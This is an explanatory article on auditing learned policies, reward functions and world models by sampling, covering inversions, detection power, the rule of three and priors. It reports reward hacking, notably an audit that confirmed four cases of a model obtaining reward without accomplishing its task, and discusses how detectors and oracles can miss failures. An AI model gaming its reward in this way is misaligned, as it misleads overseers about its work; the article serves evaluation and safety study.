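# Auditing learned systems by sampling: what a counterexample proves and what a clean run does not

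## What is an audit by sampling, and what does it compare?

An audit by sampling checks a system that has learned its behaviour from data. The auditor runs the system on a finite number of cases and looks for one where it doesn't do what people want. Engineers rely on such audits because a trained neural network contains no readable list of rules to inspect, and because it may meet far more situations than anyone can test. They use the same method on learned reward functions, which score behaviour, and learned simulators, which predict its consequences. Engineers use both to build and judge such systems.

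One confirmed failure refutes the claim that a system never fails. A run that finds no failures supports the claim only to the extent that the run was likely to find a failure if one existed, which depends on which cases the auditor tried and how many.

### Policies and their values

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function assigns a number to what happened. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, either a single action (a deterministic policy) or a set of probabilities over actions (a stochastic policy). Running a policy once produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount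 factor γ that makes each step count for less than the one before. The *value* of a policy π, written J(π), is its average return.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, work with a second way of writing the same number. For each state s and action a, let F(s,a) be the policy's *visit count*: how often, in expectation, it takes action a in state s, where a visit at step t counts as γ to the power t. Then

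J(π) = Σ R(s,a) · F(s,a),

where R is the reward function and the sum runs over all states and actions. Mathematicians call this an inner product and write it ⟨R, F⟩.

A toy world from the same paper illustrates the formula. It has two states, 0 and 1. The action determines the next state, a fair coin flip determines the starting state, and γ is 1/2. A policy that always picks state 1 starts in each state with probability 1/2 and is in state 1 from the second step on. Those later steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. The policy's visit counts are therefore 0.5 for moving from 0 to 1 and 1.5 for staying in 1. If the move earns a reward of 3 and staying earns 1, the policy's value is 0.5 × 3 + 1.5 × 1 = 3.

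The formula separates reward (R) from what happens (F), and either factor can contain errors. A faulty reward function makes only the values in R wrong, while a faulty simulator makes only F wrong, because it sends the policy to the wrong states.

### What auditors set side by side

The *proxy* is the learned or simplified thing under audit, and the *reference* is what the auditor compares it with. Three pairings of proxy and reference are common.

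The simplest kind of audit compares a learned policy with a stated requirement. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) gives the standard engineering definition of a *counterexample* as a trajectory on which the system's output violates the specification. One such trajectory is enough to show a violation, without comparing the policy to another. The auditor does need an *oracle*, a procedure that decides whether a given trajectory counts as a failure, and this can be hard to provide. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter AI model, describes an audit of 4,352 trajectories for reward hacking, which it defines as behaviour that obtains reward without accomplishing the task. The developers examined whole trajectories instead of trusting the final answers, looked for signals such as high reward after suspiciously little work,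 and used each confirmed case to update their detectors. They confirmed four cases, all from repeated runs of one task. These cases refute the claim that the model never hacks its reward. For the other 4,348 trajectories, the audit shows only that the detectors and reviewers confirmed no hacking, and the value of that result depends on how reliable the detectors are.

A second kind of audit compares a learned reward function with the true reward. Developers learn a reward function from human demonstrations or preferences when they cannot write down what they want, and the result may reward the wrong thing. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained one on a small grid where an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block. The learned function closely matched the true reward on familiar cases, but it had learned to output 0 if a goal block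 was visible after the move and 1 otherwise. When the researchers removed the goal block, the function output nearly 1 even though the agent had reached nothing.

When a policy trained on a learned reward function behaves badly, the reward function may be wrong or the training may have failed, as Michaud and colleagues point out. Scoring a fixed collection of policies under both the learned reward and the true reward avoids this ambiguity, because the comparison doesn't depend on how well the policies were trained. The true reward is seldom available as a formula, since there would be little need to learn a reward that someone could write down, so in practice the reference is often a human judgement of each trajectory.

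The remaining pairing compares a *world model*, a learned model of how the environment responds to actions, with the real environment. Robotics laboratories have taken up this comparison because hardware trials are slow and sometimes dangerous. If a policy can act inside a video model that predicts what the robot's cameras would see, the laboratory can compare many policies without risking damage. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a study of such evaluators, states that the world model's scores for a set of policies should match real-world results in ranking, predicted successes and risk profile.

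### Inversions

Ranking is the part of that requirement that matters most here, and it has an exact definition. An *inversion* is a pair of policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_reference(π) < J_reference(π′).

Both inequalities are strict. If the proxy scores two policies equally while the reference ranks one higher, the proxy fails to distinguish them, but the pair is not an inversion.

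Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains an inversion. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, extend the definition to world models, using the word *exploitable*. A hackable reward is one under which some change of policy would look like an improvement but make things worse. Neither word implies that training ever makes such a change, and Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

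An audit looks at the order of the policies rather than at how far off the proxy's numbers are, mostly because people use proxies to choose between policies, and a choice depends on differences. If a world model underrates every policy by the same 20 points, its numbers are poor but every comparison it yields is right. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) explains more generally that the error in a comparison is the difference between the errors on the two policies, so whatever the two errors share cancels. In *WorldGym* (2025), a world model considerably overestimated how well a robot policy would do with increasing amounts of noise added, but it still put the noisy versions in the right order.

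The cancellation can also fail, even for a world model that looks respectable on average. *PrimeSim* (2026) compares two world models on eight robot policies, with a conventional simulator as the reference. One of them ordered all eight exactly as the simulator did. The other had a correlation of 0.91 with the simulator's success rates but underrated the best policies. The two strongest succeeded 82.0% and 85.0% of the time in the simulator, and the model underestimated them by 12.7 and 18.3 points. Subtraction gives predicted rates of 69.3% and 66.7%, so the best policy of the eight comes out below the second best. The errors differ by 5.6 points, the true gap was only 3, and the order flips. (With 300 trials per policy, 3 points is nine trials, which is thin evidence that the reference ranks these two policies correctly in the first place.)

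A large numerical mismatch can also be harmless for reward functions. Michaud and colleagues tested their faulty grid reward in a world with two goal blocks. Its outputs were badly wrong there, but policies trained on it did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. They could easily describe a world where it would fail, though. If the world also contained an object that deleted all the goal blocks when touched, the faulty function would reward heading straight for it.

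### The audit, step by step

An audit for inversions has six steps.

1. **Fix the claim and its policy set.** The claim is that no pair of policies in a stated set is an inversion. The set is part of the claim, since a proxy can be faultless on a handful of similar policies and wrong on a wider collection.
2. **Draw policies from the set.** The Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, took eight versions of its own robot policy. Ariq and Ahmad took 45 for each of two simulated tasks, saving five snapshots from each of nine training runs. Both are samples of convenience: these are policies that somebody happened to have trained.
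3. **Run them.** For a reward function one set of trajectories will do, because both rewards can score the same behaviour. A world model needs two sets, one inside the model and one in the environment. The Google DeepMind team matched the two by starting the video model from the robot's own first camera images, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction.
4. **Score them under proxy and reference.** The scores are averages over a limited number of runs, so they estimate the values and do not equal them. Ariq and Ahmad used 128 imagined runs and 50 real ones per policy ("real" here meaning the physics simulator that served as their environment).
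5. **Compare every pair.** With n policies there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which makes 28 for eight policies and 990 for 45. Comparisons therefore accumulate much faster than the cost of running policies, although they overlap heavily, since each policy figures in many of them.
6. **Report.** The auditor states either the inversions, with the scores on both sides, or that there were none among the policies drawn, along with how many there were and how the auditor chose them.

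Published audits often summarise the fifth step in one number. The Gemini Robotics Team reports a "mean maximum rank violation", which takes, for each policy, the largest gap in real success rate between it and any policy that the world model fails to rank correctly against it, then averages these gaps over the policies. This is slightly stricter than looking for inversions, because it also counts ties in the predicted rates between policies whose real rates differ. Others report how common inversions are. In Ariq and Ahmad's walking task, 4.4% of pairs from the same training run were inversions, compared with 19.1% of pairs from runs that differed only in their random seed. These results come from one small preprint, but they show how much the share of inversions can depend on which policies an auditor compares.

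The claim fixed in the first step, though, is false whether the inversion rate is 4.4% or 19.1%. The claim is universal: *for every* π and π′ in the set, the pair is not an inversion. Its denial is existential: *there is* a pair that is an inversion. The audit therefore either finds an inversion, which is a counterexample and makes the claim false, or finds none, which makes it a *clean run*. The policy-against-requirement audit has the same form, with "no trajectory breaks the requirement" in place of "no pair disagrees". An auditor willing to accept a few inversions can audit a different claim, such as that they make up under 5% of pairs, but has to state that claim at the start.

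A clean run can mean that no counterexample exists or that the audit missed one. To judge which is more likely, we need to know the audit's *detection power*, the probability that it would have found a counterexample of a given kind if one existed.

### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. A household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. It decides once which rooms to clean, so a deterministic policy is a choice of rooms, and there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such policies. Three digits describe each policy, in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen, with 1 for a room the robot cleans and 0 for a room it skips. These digits serve as visit counts, and the policy's value is their inner product with the rewards for the three rooms.

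The owner cares about all the rooms equally, so the true reward is (1, 1, 1). The robot's reward function counts only the attic, so the proxy is (1, 0, 0). For example, cleaning the bedroom and kitchen is the policy (0, 1, 1). Its true value is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 and its proxy value is 0.

| Rooms cleaned | Value under the true reward | Value under the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 |
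| Bedroom | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 1 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 1 |

Eight policies make 28 pairs. The proxy assigns different values to two policies only when exactly one of them cleans the attic, which is true of 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. The policy that cleans the attic always gets the higher proxy value, so an inversion requires the other policy to clean more rooms. A policy that skips the attic cleans at most two rooms, and one that includes it cleans at least one. The only inversion is therefore between cleaning the attic alone (true value 1, proxy value 1) and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (true value 2, proxy value 0). If a robot switches from the second policy to the first, the proxy value rises by 1 and the true value falls by 1.

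Of the other 27 pairs, the proxy and true reward strictly agree on 11 and both give a tie on 2. On the remaining 14, one gives a tie and the other does not. Some of these ties can lead to worse results. For example, the proxy gives the attic alone the same score as the whole house, so a robot that maximises it may stop after one room and earn two points less true reward than it could. The definition of an inversion deliberately excludes such ties, so an audit for inversions will not report them.

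If the robot's proxy reward includes the bedroom as well as the attic, (1, 1, 0), no pair among the eight policies is an inversion, even though the proxy still leaves out the kitchen. An auditor who samples only some of the eight policies cannot reliably tell this proxy from (1, 0, 0) by looking for inversions. Under (1, 0, 0), a sample gives a clean run unless it includes both the attic-only policy and the bedroom-and-kitchen policy.

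## Why does one counterexample settle the question?

The claim that a set of policies contains no inversions implies that any given pair is not an inversion. A single inversion therefore makes the claim false, however many other pairs agree. This is modus tollens: if A implies B and B is false, then A is false. If proxy and reference agree on a thousand pairs, the claim may be true, but pair 1,001 could still be an inversion. Agreement proves the claim only when every pair has been checked.

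### Popper's swans and Dijkstra's multiplier

The philosopher Karl Popper built a theory of science on this asymmetry in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He argues that seeing any number of white swans does not justify concluding that all swans are white. Scientists can, however, deduce predictions from a theory and test them. A failed prediction falsifies the theory, while a successful one supports it only until some later test overthrows it. Popper refuses to call a theory that has passed its tests true, or even probable. He argues that any rule for reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones would itself be a universal statement, so it would need a further rule to justify it, and so on without end.

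An auditor who draws policies at random from a stated set is slightly better placed than Popper's scientist. The auditor can use probability theory to work out how far the sample is likely to differ from the set, so a clean run can support a claim about how common inversions are, though it still can't establish that there are none.

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) made the corresponding argument about machines. A computer at his university had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, about 18 million billion, and each took tens of microseconds, so testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. That leaves what Dijkstra calls "testing by sampling", which may miss whole classes of critical multiplications.

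He also explains why anyone would want the universal claim. The multiplier performs a negligible fraction of the possible multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so its users need all of them to be right. Developers who use a proxy to choose between policies are in a similar position, because they don't know which policies training will produce.

Dijkstra's remark that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence" follows from this argument for the mechanisms he was writing about, which have too many inputs to try and which testers treat as black boxes. But the cleaning robot has only eight policies, so an auditor who compares all 28 pairs under exact values and finds no inversions has shown that there are none.

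### Counterexamples as certificates

Anyone can also check a counterexample quickly, though finding it may take great effort. Computer scientists call this kind of evidence a *certificate*. A wrong product in Dijkstra's multiplier might take centuries to find, but whoever found it would only have to write down the two factors, and a sceptic could do the multiplication on paper.

For a policy that breaks a requirement, the certificate is the exact version of the policy, the starting state and the random numbers used in the run. A second person can replay the run and see the same failure if the simulator does the same thing every time, but not every simulator does. Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, encountered this problem with Bipedal Walker, a simulated two-legged robot. Its physics engine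 accumulates rounding errors, so identical actions can lead to different states. Without exact replay, a sceptic has to trust the recording or run the policy until it fails again.

When replay is exact, how the auditor found the counterexample doesn't matter. Even if it came from a rival company or a lucky guess, replaying it produces the same failure. The value of a clean run, however, depends on how the auditor picked the cases.

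### What a counterexample leaves open

One failure refutes a universal claim, whether failures are rare or common. The auditor often can't tell which from that failure alone, particularly after searching for failures on purpose. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) tests policies in worlds where an action can have several outcomes. Its search favours the outcomes that look closest to danger, and its model lists the possible outcomes without their probabilities. An unsafe run found this way proves that the policy can fail, but the auditor can't calculate from the model how often it would.

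A counterexample doesn't have to be serious either. An inversion can be slight, and so can a bug as Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues define it in *Debugging a Policy*: a state from which some other policy would do better, by however little. They tested neural policies on standard planning problems. In one, called Gripper, the policy reached its goal from every test state, but 90.1% of those states still counted as bugs because a plan-improvement tool found a better route from them.

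Ordinary use may also never trigger the failure. A wrong product in the multiplier does no harm if nobody asks for that product during the machine's lifetime. Someone deciding whether to release a system may therefore care more about a claim that a single failure doesn't refute, such as that the system fails in fewer than one run in a thousand.

### The assumptions behind a reported failure

This all assumes that the reported counterexample is real. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. The prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments and on other parts of physics, so a failed prediction shows that either the hypothesis or something else it relied on is false, but not which. W. V. Quine extended the argument to knowledge in general in 1951, and philosophers now call it the Duhem-Quine thesis.

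Popper accepted much of this. In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) writes that scientists derive predictions with the help of other statements they already accept, and even that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced". A defender can always call the results unreliable, or say that the discrepancy will disappear as understanding improves. He recalls that people used both arguments to defend Newton's mechanics against Einstein.

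In an audit, the bundle looks like this:

(claim and assumption 1 and … and assumption n) → no counterexample reported.

A reported counterexample shows that the claim or at least one of the audit's assumptions is false. But an audit has far fewer assumptions than a physical theory, and an auditor can test them one at a time. The important ones concern noise in the scores, the oracle or reference, the simulator, and whether any policy could have avoided the failure.

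### Noise

Since an auditor only estimates the values, chance can put two policies in the wrong order, and this becomes more likely to happen somewhere as the number of comparisons grows. Suppose an auditor has 45 policies, as Ariq and Ahmad did for each task, and all 45 are equally good under the reference, so there is no inversion to find. The auditor reports an inversion whenever a statistical test with a 5% error rate indicates that the reference reverses the proxy's order. The 45 policies form 990 pairs, so the expected number of false reports is 990 × 0.05 = 49.5. The pairs overlap, but that doesn't change the expected number, because expectations add even when the events are related.

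Fifty false reports is close to the worst case for such a test. False reports become rarer if the policies that score higher on the proxy really do score higher on the reference. An auditor who skips the test and compares only the averages would report nearly 500 false inversions, because equally good policies come out in the wrong order about half the time.

The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. For each pair, the auditor computes a confidence interval for the difference in value, with an error rate of 0.05/990, or about 0.00005. The chance that at least one of the 990 intervals misses the true difference is then at most 990 × 0.05/990 = 5%. The auditor reports an inversion only if the whole interval lies on the wrong side of zero.

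For example, suppose the proxy prefers policy π to policy π′, but in 50 real runs each, π succeeds 20 times and π′ 30 times. The difference is 20 percentage points in favour of π′, with a standard error of about 9.8 points. An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 0.8 to 39.2 points, and excludes zero, so this looks like an inversion. The corrected interval extends about 4.05 standard errors each way, from roughly −20 to 60 points. It includes zero, so the evidence is not sufficient to confirm an inversion. At the same success rates, the auditor would need about 200 runs per policy to confirm it. (These figures use the normal approximation, which is rough at such a small error rate.) If the proxy's scores are also estimates, as they are for a world model, each pair needs a second interval for the proxy's difference. This doubles the number of intervals to 1,980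 but raises the multiplier only from about 4.05 to about 4.2.

Running 45 policies 200 times each may be impractical. The auditor can instead use the original runs to pick out suspicious pairs and run only those policies again. If there is just one suspicious pair, an ordinary 95% interval from the new runs is enough. The interval can't include the original runs, because luck in those runs partly determined which pair the auditor chose. So how the auditor found the counterexample matters when scores are noisy, unlike with an exact replay.

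The correction widens the intervals, which also makes real inversions harder to detect. A corrected audit that finds nothing therefore has less detection power than you would expect from its number of comparisons.

### A mistaken oracle or reference

An inversion shows that the proxy and the reference disagree, but not which of them is right. Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot has closed off the bedroom and kitchen and cares only about the attic. Then the proxy (1, 0, 0) was correct and the reference (1, 1, 1) was wrong, although the four numbers in the inversion are the same. Mehta and colleagues describe a general method, *differential testing*, in which testers give the same input to two independent systems and compare the outputs. A difference indicates an error in one of the two, and the testers still have to find out which.

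Software testers call the difficulty of knowing the right answer the *oracle problem*. It hardly arises for a multiplier, because people can compute the product another way. It's much harder when the right answer has to come from a person judging whether a robot has tidied a room properly, or from a program looking for signs of cheating.

Even a good oracle produces false alarms if it judges enough cases. An oracle that wrongly failed one sound trajectory in a thousand would produce about four false failures in the 4,352 trajectories of the *Occamy-1.0* audit, as many as that audit confirmed. All four of those cases came from one task, which makes random errors an unlikely explanation, because they would usually be spread over several tasks. But an oracle that consistently misjudged that task would produce the same cluster. To rule this out, somebody has to read the trajectories, as the developers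 did, or have a second judge assess them without seeing the first verdict.

### Failures that no policy could avoid

A policy can break a requirement in a situation where any policy would have broken it. Jain and colleagues give the example of a car hit by an object that no manoeuvre could have avoided. The driving policy isn't at fault for that crash, but it would be at fault if it accelerated towards a wall.

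Steinmetz and colleagues turn this distinction into a definition. Let Vπ(s) be how well policy π does from state s, and V*(s) how well the best possible policy does from there. The state is a bug in π if

|Vπ(s) − V*(s)| > 0.

The *bug confirmation problem* is to decide whether a given state meets this condition. It is hard because V*(s) is the value of an optimal solution, and people train policies largely for problems they can't solve optimally.

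Bounds on V*(s) are often easier to compute. When the value is a cost, an optimistic bound is a number that the best cost can't be below, and a pessimistic bound is one that it can't be above. Say the policy reaches its goal at a cost of 12. An optimistic bound of 5 doesn't help to convict it, since the best possible cost might be 5 or might be 12. A pessimistic bound of 9 does, because some policy must achieve 9 or less, so this one wastes at least 3. (An optimistic bound of 12 would clear the policy, since nothing could then do better.)

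Steinmetz and colleagues prove that comparing a state with a second state doesn't get more out of the optimistic bounds, although they had hoped it might. Whenever such a comparison confirms a bug, the pessimistic bound for the first state is already better than the policy's own result. In practice, confirming a bug means finding a better solution. This is hard, but it gives the auditor another certificate, because anyone can run the better solution and compare it with the policy's.

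The distinction changes the results a great deal. Steinmetz and colleagues generated test states by short random walks in ten planning problems, then examined the states from which the policy failed to reach its goal. In six of the problems every failure was avoidable, because the effects of any action could be undone and a solution therefore always existed. Three others contain dead ends, states from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal. Here the avoidable share of the failures was 4.6%, 1.1% and zero. The zero came from a problem called Spanner, where the policy failed from about 140 of 143 test states on average. The random walks had led into dead ends before the policy took over. (In the tenth problem, Gripper, there were no failures.)

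Those shares come from perfect oracles, which rely on special features of each problem. A more general oracle tried every sequence of up to two actions and then let the policy continue. If the policy reached its goal from any of the resulting states, the original failure was avoidable. This method confirmed 97.8% of the avoidable failures in one problem but only 19.8% in another, so a failure may be avoidable even if an oracle can't confirm it.

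Safety was easier to settle than cost. Jain and colleagues could usually decide in a fraction of a second whether a safe alternative existed. The states leading up to a crash may all count as bugs, including the corner the car turned 27 steps earlier, so they also looked for the decision that caused the crash. They define a *fault* as a decision that takes the system from a state where some policy can guarantee safety to one where none can. Their best method found at least one fault in 86% of the unsafe runs, and usually exactly one.

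Mehta and colleagues' tool, AIProbe, separates the two kinds of failure without looking inside the policy. It varies the settings of a simulated environment, such as grid size and obstacle positions, and samples evenly over the range of each setting. For each resulting task, a planner searches for any sequence of actions that reaches the goal safely. The planner can take the same actions as the agent but doesn't use the agent's model of the world. When the agent fails, AIProbe records an agent error if the planner succeeded, and attributes the failure to the environment if the planner found no solution.

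In Lava, a grid where the agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava, about 6,815 of 10,000 tasks had no solution. The standard agent failed on those and solved all the others. Counting every failure would have given a failure rate of 68%, although none was the agent's fault. When the researchers removed the information about lava from the agent's model, AIProbe found about 2,138 agent errors among the solvable tasks. In another test, three agents had to occupy three landmarks without colliding. Agent errors rose from about 98 to almost 9,000 when the agents could not see one another and were trained without a penalty for collisions.

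The planner's verdicts differ in reliability for the same reason an audit's outcomes do. Finding a solution proves that a task is possible, but finding none proves that it is impossible only if the search was exhaustive. For Lava, the researchers compared the planner with a breadth-first search, which works through all the possibilities in order of length, and both methods found the same number of impossible tasks. In the game Flappy Bird, the planner ran out of time on about 7,700 of 10,000 tasks, so any failures on those tasks could be the learned system's fault or the result of an impossible task. The planner requires a deterministic simulator, so it couldn't be used to determine the cause of the robot's failures in Bipedal Walker, which occurred in about 7,880 of 10,000 cases.

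The wording of the audited claim determines whether an unavoidable failure refutes it. Such a failure refutes "this policy never breaks the requirement", and someone about to put a robot in a warehouse needs to know that. It doesn't refute the narrower claim "this policy never breaks the requirement when it could have been met", which matters more to a developer deciding whether to retrain, because training can't make an impossible task possible.

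### Failures that occur only in the simulator

AIProbe's planner and agent run in the same simulator, so an error in that simulator affects both. If the simulated floor is more slippery than the real one, a robot may fall in the simulator but walk normally in the laboratory. The fall refutes a claim about the simulated robot but doesn't settle the claim about the real one. A similar problem arises in model checking when a simplified model allows behaviour that the real system can't produce.

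Such failures can be common. For the best policy in *PrimeSim*, the less accurate world model predicted failure in 33.3% of trials, compared with 15.0% in the reference. More than half of the predicted failures therefore had no counterpart in the reference, and an auditor who took one failed run from that model as proof of a real failure would more likely have been wrong than right.

An auditor can check a failure found in simulation by repeating the case in the real environment, which takes much less work than running the whole audit there. If that would be dangerous, the auditor can run the case in a second simulator that other people built on different assumptions, or measure the physical effect that caused the failure.

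None of these checks is free of assumptions either. A laboratory trial relies on sensors, and a second judge can be mistaken too, so someone determined to defend the system can always find something else to doubt. Popper answers with a rule of method, not a proof, that scientists should adopt no procedure that protects a statement from falsification. Auditors can apply this rule because each excuse implies a prediction they can test. If noise caused the inversion, it should disappear in fresh runs. If the simulator caused the fall, the real robot should stay on its feet. A developer who offers such an excuse should be willing to run the test, and a repeat of the failure would refute the excuse.

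## How much does a clean run of a given size show?

A clean run is strong evidence against frequent failures but weak evidence against rare ones, and a larger run can rule out rarer failures. Suppose an auditor draws n cases independently and at random from a pool, and the system fails on a fraction p of the pool. Each draw is clean with probability 1 − p, so all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n.

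### The rule of three

If p is high, a clean run takes a lot of luck. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't reject is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np is close to −ln 0.05, or 2.996. The bound is therefore about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the *rule of three*.

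James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors' attention in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths. They advised using it for more than 30 cases. With 30 cases, the rule gives 10% and the exact bound is 9.5%, while with 10, the rule gives 30% and the exact bound is 26%.

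After 1,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.3%. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures. The table shows how likely a run of 1,000 trials is to catch at least one failure at various failure rates.

| True failure rate | Failures in a million uses | Chance that 1,000 trials find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | over 99.9% |
| 0.3% | 3,000 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 63% |
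| 0.01% | 100 | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1% |

The upper bound on the failure rate never reaches zero, however many trials the auditor runs, so a clean run can't show that no failure exists. Dividing the bound by ten takes ten times as many trials. The bound also applies only to the distribution the auditor sampled from, and people may use the system on a different mix of cases.

The trials have to be independent too. Suppose a laboratory runs a robot 100 times in each of ten randomly chosen rooms, and whether the robot fails depends entirely on the room. The 1,000 clean trials then provide no more evidence than ten trials, one per room, and the robot could still fail in up to 26% of rooms.

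Audits for inversions have the same problem, because pairs of policies overlap. An auditor who finds no inversions among 45 policies has compared 990 pairs, but these are not 990 independent tests. Treating them as independent would put the inversion rate below 3/990, or 0.3%, when it could be much higher. Suppose the proxy ranks one unusual kind of policy above all the others, although it is worse than all of them. If that kind makes up 6.4% of the policy set, about 12% of all pairs are inversions. A random sample of 45 policies will still include none of that kind about 5% of the time, and the audit will then be clean. A clean audit of 45 policies therefore can't rule out an inversion rate of 12%, which is 40 times the rate calculated by treating the pairs as independent.

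### Sampling the cleaning robot

The cleaning robot has 28 pairs of policies, and its attic-only proxy produces one inversion. An auditor who draws pairs at random, putting each one back before the next draw, has a 27/28 chance of missing the inversion on each draw. The chance of missing it in all 20 of 20 draws is (27/28)^20, or about 48%. The auditor needs 83 draws for a 95% chance of finding it, almost three times the number of pairs.

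Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives a general formula. An auditor needs ln(1/η)/ε independent draws to detect a failure of rate ε with probability 1 − η. With ε = 1/28 and η = 0.05, this comes to 84 draws, slightly more than the exact minimum. The average wait for the first detection is 1/ε, or 28 draws.

Much of this effort is spent on repeated pairs. Twenty different pairs would miss the inversion with probability 8/28, or 29%. Random sampling with replacement makes sense when the set is so large that repeats are rare, as it is for most learned systems.

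### From detection power to probability

The rule of three puts an upper bound on how often a system fails. An auditor may instead want to know the probability that the system has a flaw at all, given that the audit found none. Bayes' theorem gives this probability, but it requires a *prior*, the probability the auditor assigned to a flaw before the audit.

Let d be the audit's detection power. If the flaw exists, the audit comes out clean with probability 1 − d. If it doesn't, the audit is certain to come out clean, assuming no false alarms. A clean run therefore multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1 − d:

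odds after = odds before × (1 − d).

With an even prior, the odds start at 1 to 1. After a clean run with a power of 0.2, they are 0.8 to 1, which is a probability of 0.8/1.8, or 44%. With a power of 0.95, the probability is 0.05/1.05, or about 5%. The weak audit barely lowers the probability from its starting value of 50%, although both audits would be reported as "no counterexample found".

For example, suppose an auditor thinks the cleaning robot's proxy is equally likely to count only the attic or to count both the attic and the bedroom. The second proxy produces no inversions. A test of twenty random draws has a power of 52% against the attic-only proxy, so a clean run reduces that proxy's probability from 50% to 33%.

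The starting point matters a great deal, as the next table shows.

| Probability of a flaw before the audit | After a clean run with power 0.2 | After a clean run with power 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 44% | 5% |
| 90% | 88% | 31% |

Two people who start at 10% and 90% will still disagree after the stronger audit, but they can agree that it divided the odds by 20. An auditor can therefore report the detection power and let readers apply it to their own priors. Measuring that power usually takes a separate experiment, such as planting known flaws and counting how many the audit finds.

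Detection power also depends on how rarely the flaw causes failures. Suppose an auditor gives a 50% probability to there being no flaw, and divides the other 50% equally between flaws that cause failures at rates of 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. After 1,000 clean trials, the probability of a flaw falls only to 36%. The trials almost rule out the 1% flaw, but they provide little evidence against the 0.01% and 0.001% flaws, which now account for more than four fifths of the remaining probability of a flaw.

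### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, thinks scientists can assess evidence without a prior. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she argues that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a *severe test*, one that would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. Popper had also asked for severe tests, and Mayo measures their severity by the error rates of statistical tests. For a clean run, severity is essentially the detection power.

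How severe a test is depends on the claim being tested. A thousand clean trials severely test the claim that a system fails less than 1% of the time, because a system that failed at least that often would almost certainly have failed at least once, but they are a poor test of the claim that it fails less than 0.01% of the time, because a system with a 0.01% failure rate would have a 90% chance of passing.

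Mayo's approach and the Bayesian one diverge in the bottom right of the second table. A system that was 90% likely to have a flaw before the audit has passed a severe test, yet the probability of a flaw is still 31%. A Bayesian would say that anyone deciding whether to release the system needs to know that 31%. Mayo would reply that severity measures how well an audit has tested a claim, not how probable the claim is, and that a prior for a one-off system often has little basis. Both points seem partly right. The audit establishes only the detection power, but a decision about release also has to consider how much reason there was to expect a flaw.

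### Choosing a prior for the failure rate

An auditor who wants to predict the number of failures can put a prior on the failure rate. More than one prior can express ignorance, and the choice affects the prediction. With a uniform prior, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the prediction after 1,000 clean trials is about 1,000 failures in a million uses. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1, and the prediction is about 500. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such priors can lead to conflicting conclusions, and recommends using whatever real information is available, such as the record of similar systems.

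The same paper warns that cautious figures can backfire when people use them in further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that the rule of three becomes more pessimistic when people combine several bounds. Suppose a robot has ten parts, each of which has passed 1,000 independent trials, and the robot fails if any part fails. The rule gives each part a failure rate of up to 0.3%, and adding the ten bounds gives the robot a rate of up to 3%. But if every part failed at a rate of 0.3%, the chance of ten clean runs would be 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. Taken together, the ten clean runs limit the sum of the ten rates to about 0.3%.

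### Rates too low to test

Some systems are required to have failure rates far below any in the first table. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that they began working on the subject because some safety-critical systems were required to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours of clean operation, or about 340,000 years.

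In their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also treated the problem in Bayesian terms. If an auditor starts with no preference between failure rates and sees T hours without a failure, the probability that the system survives another t hours is

T / (T + t).

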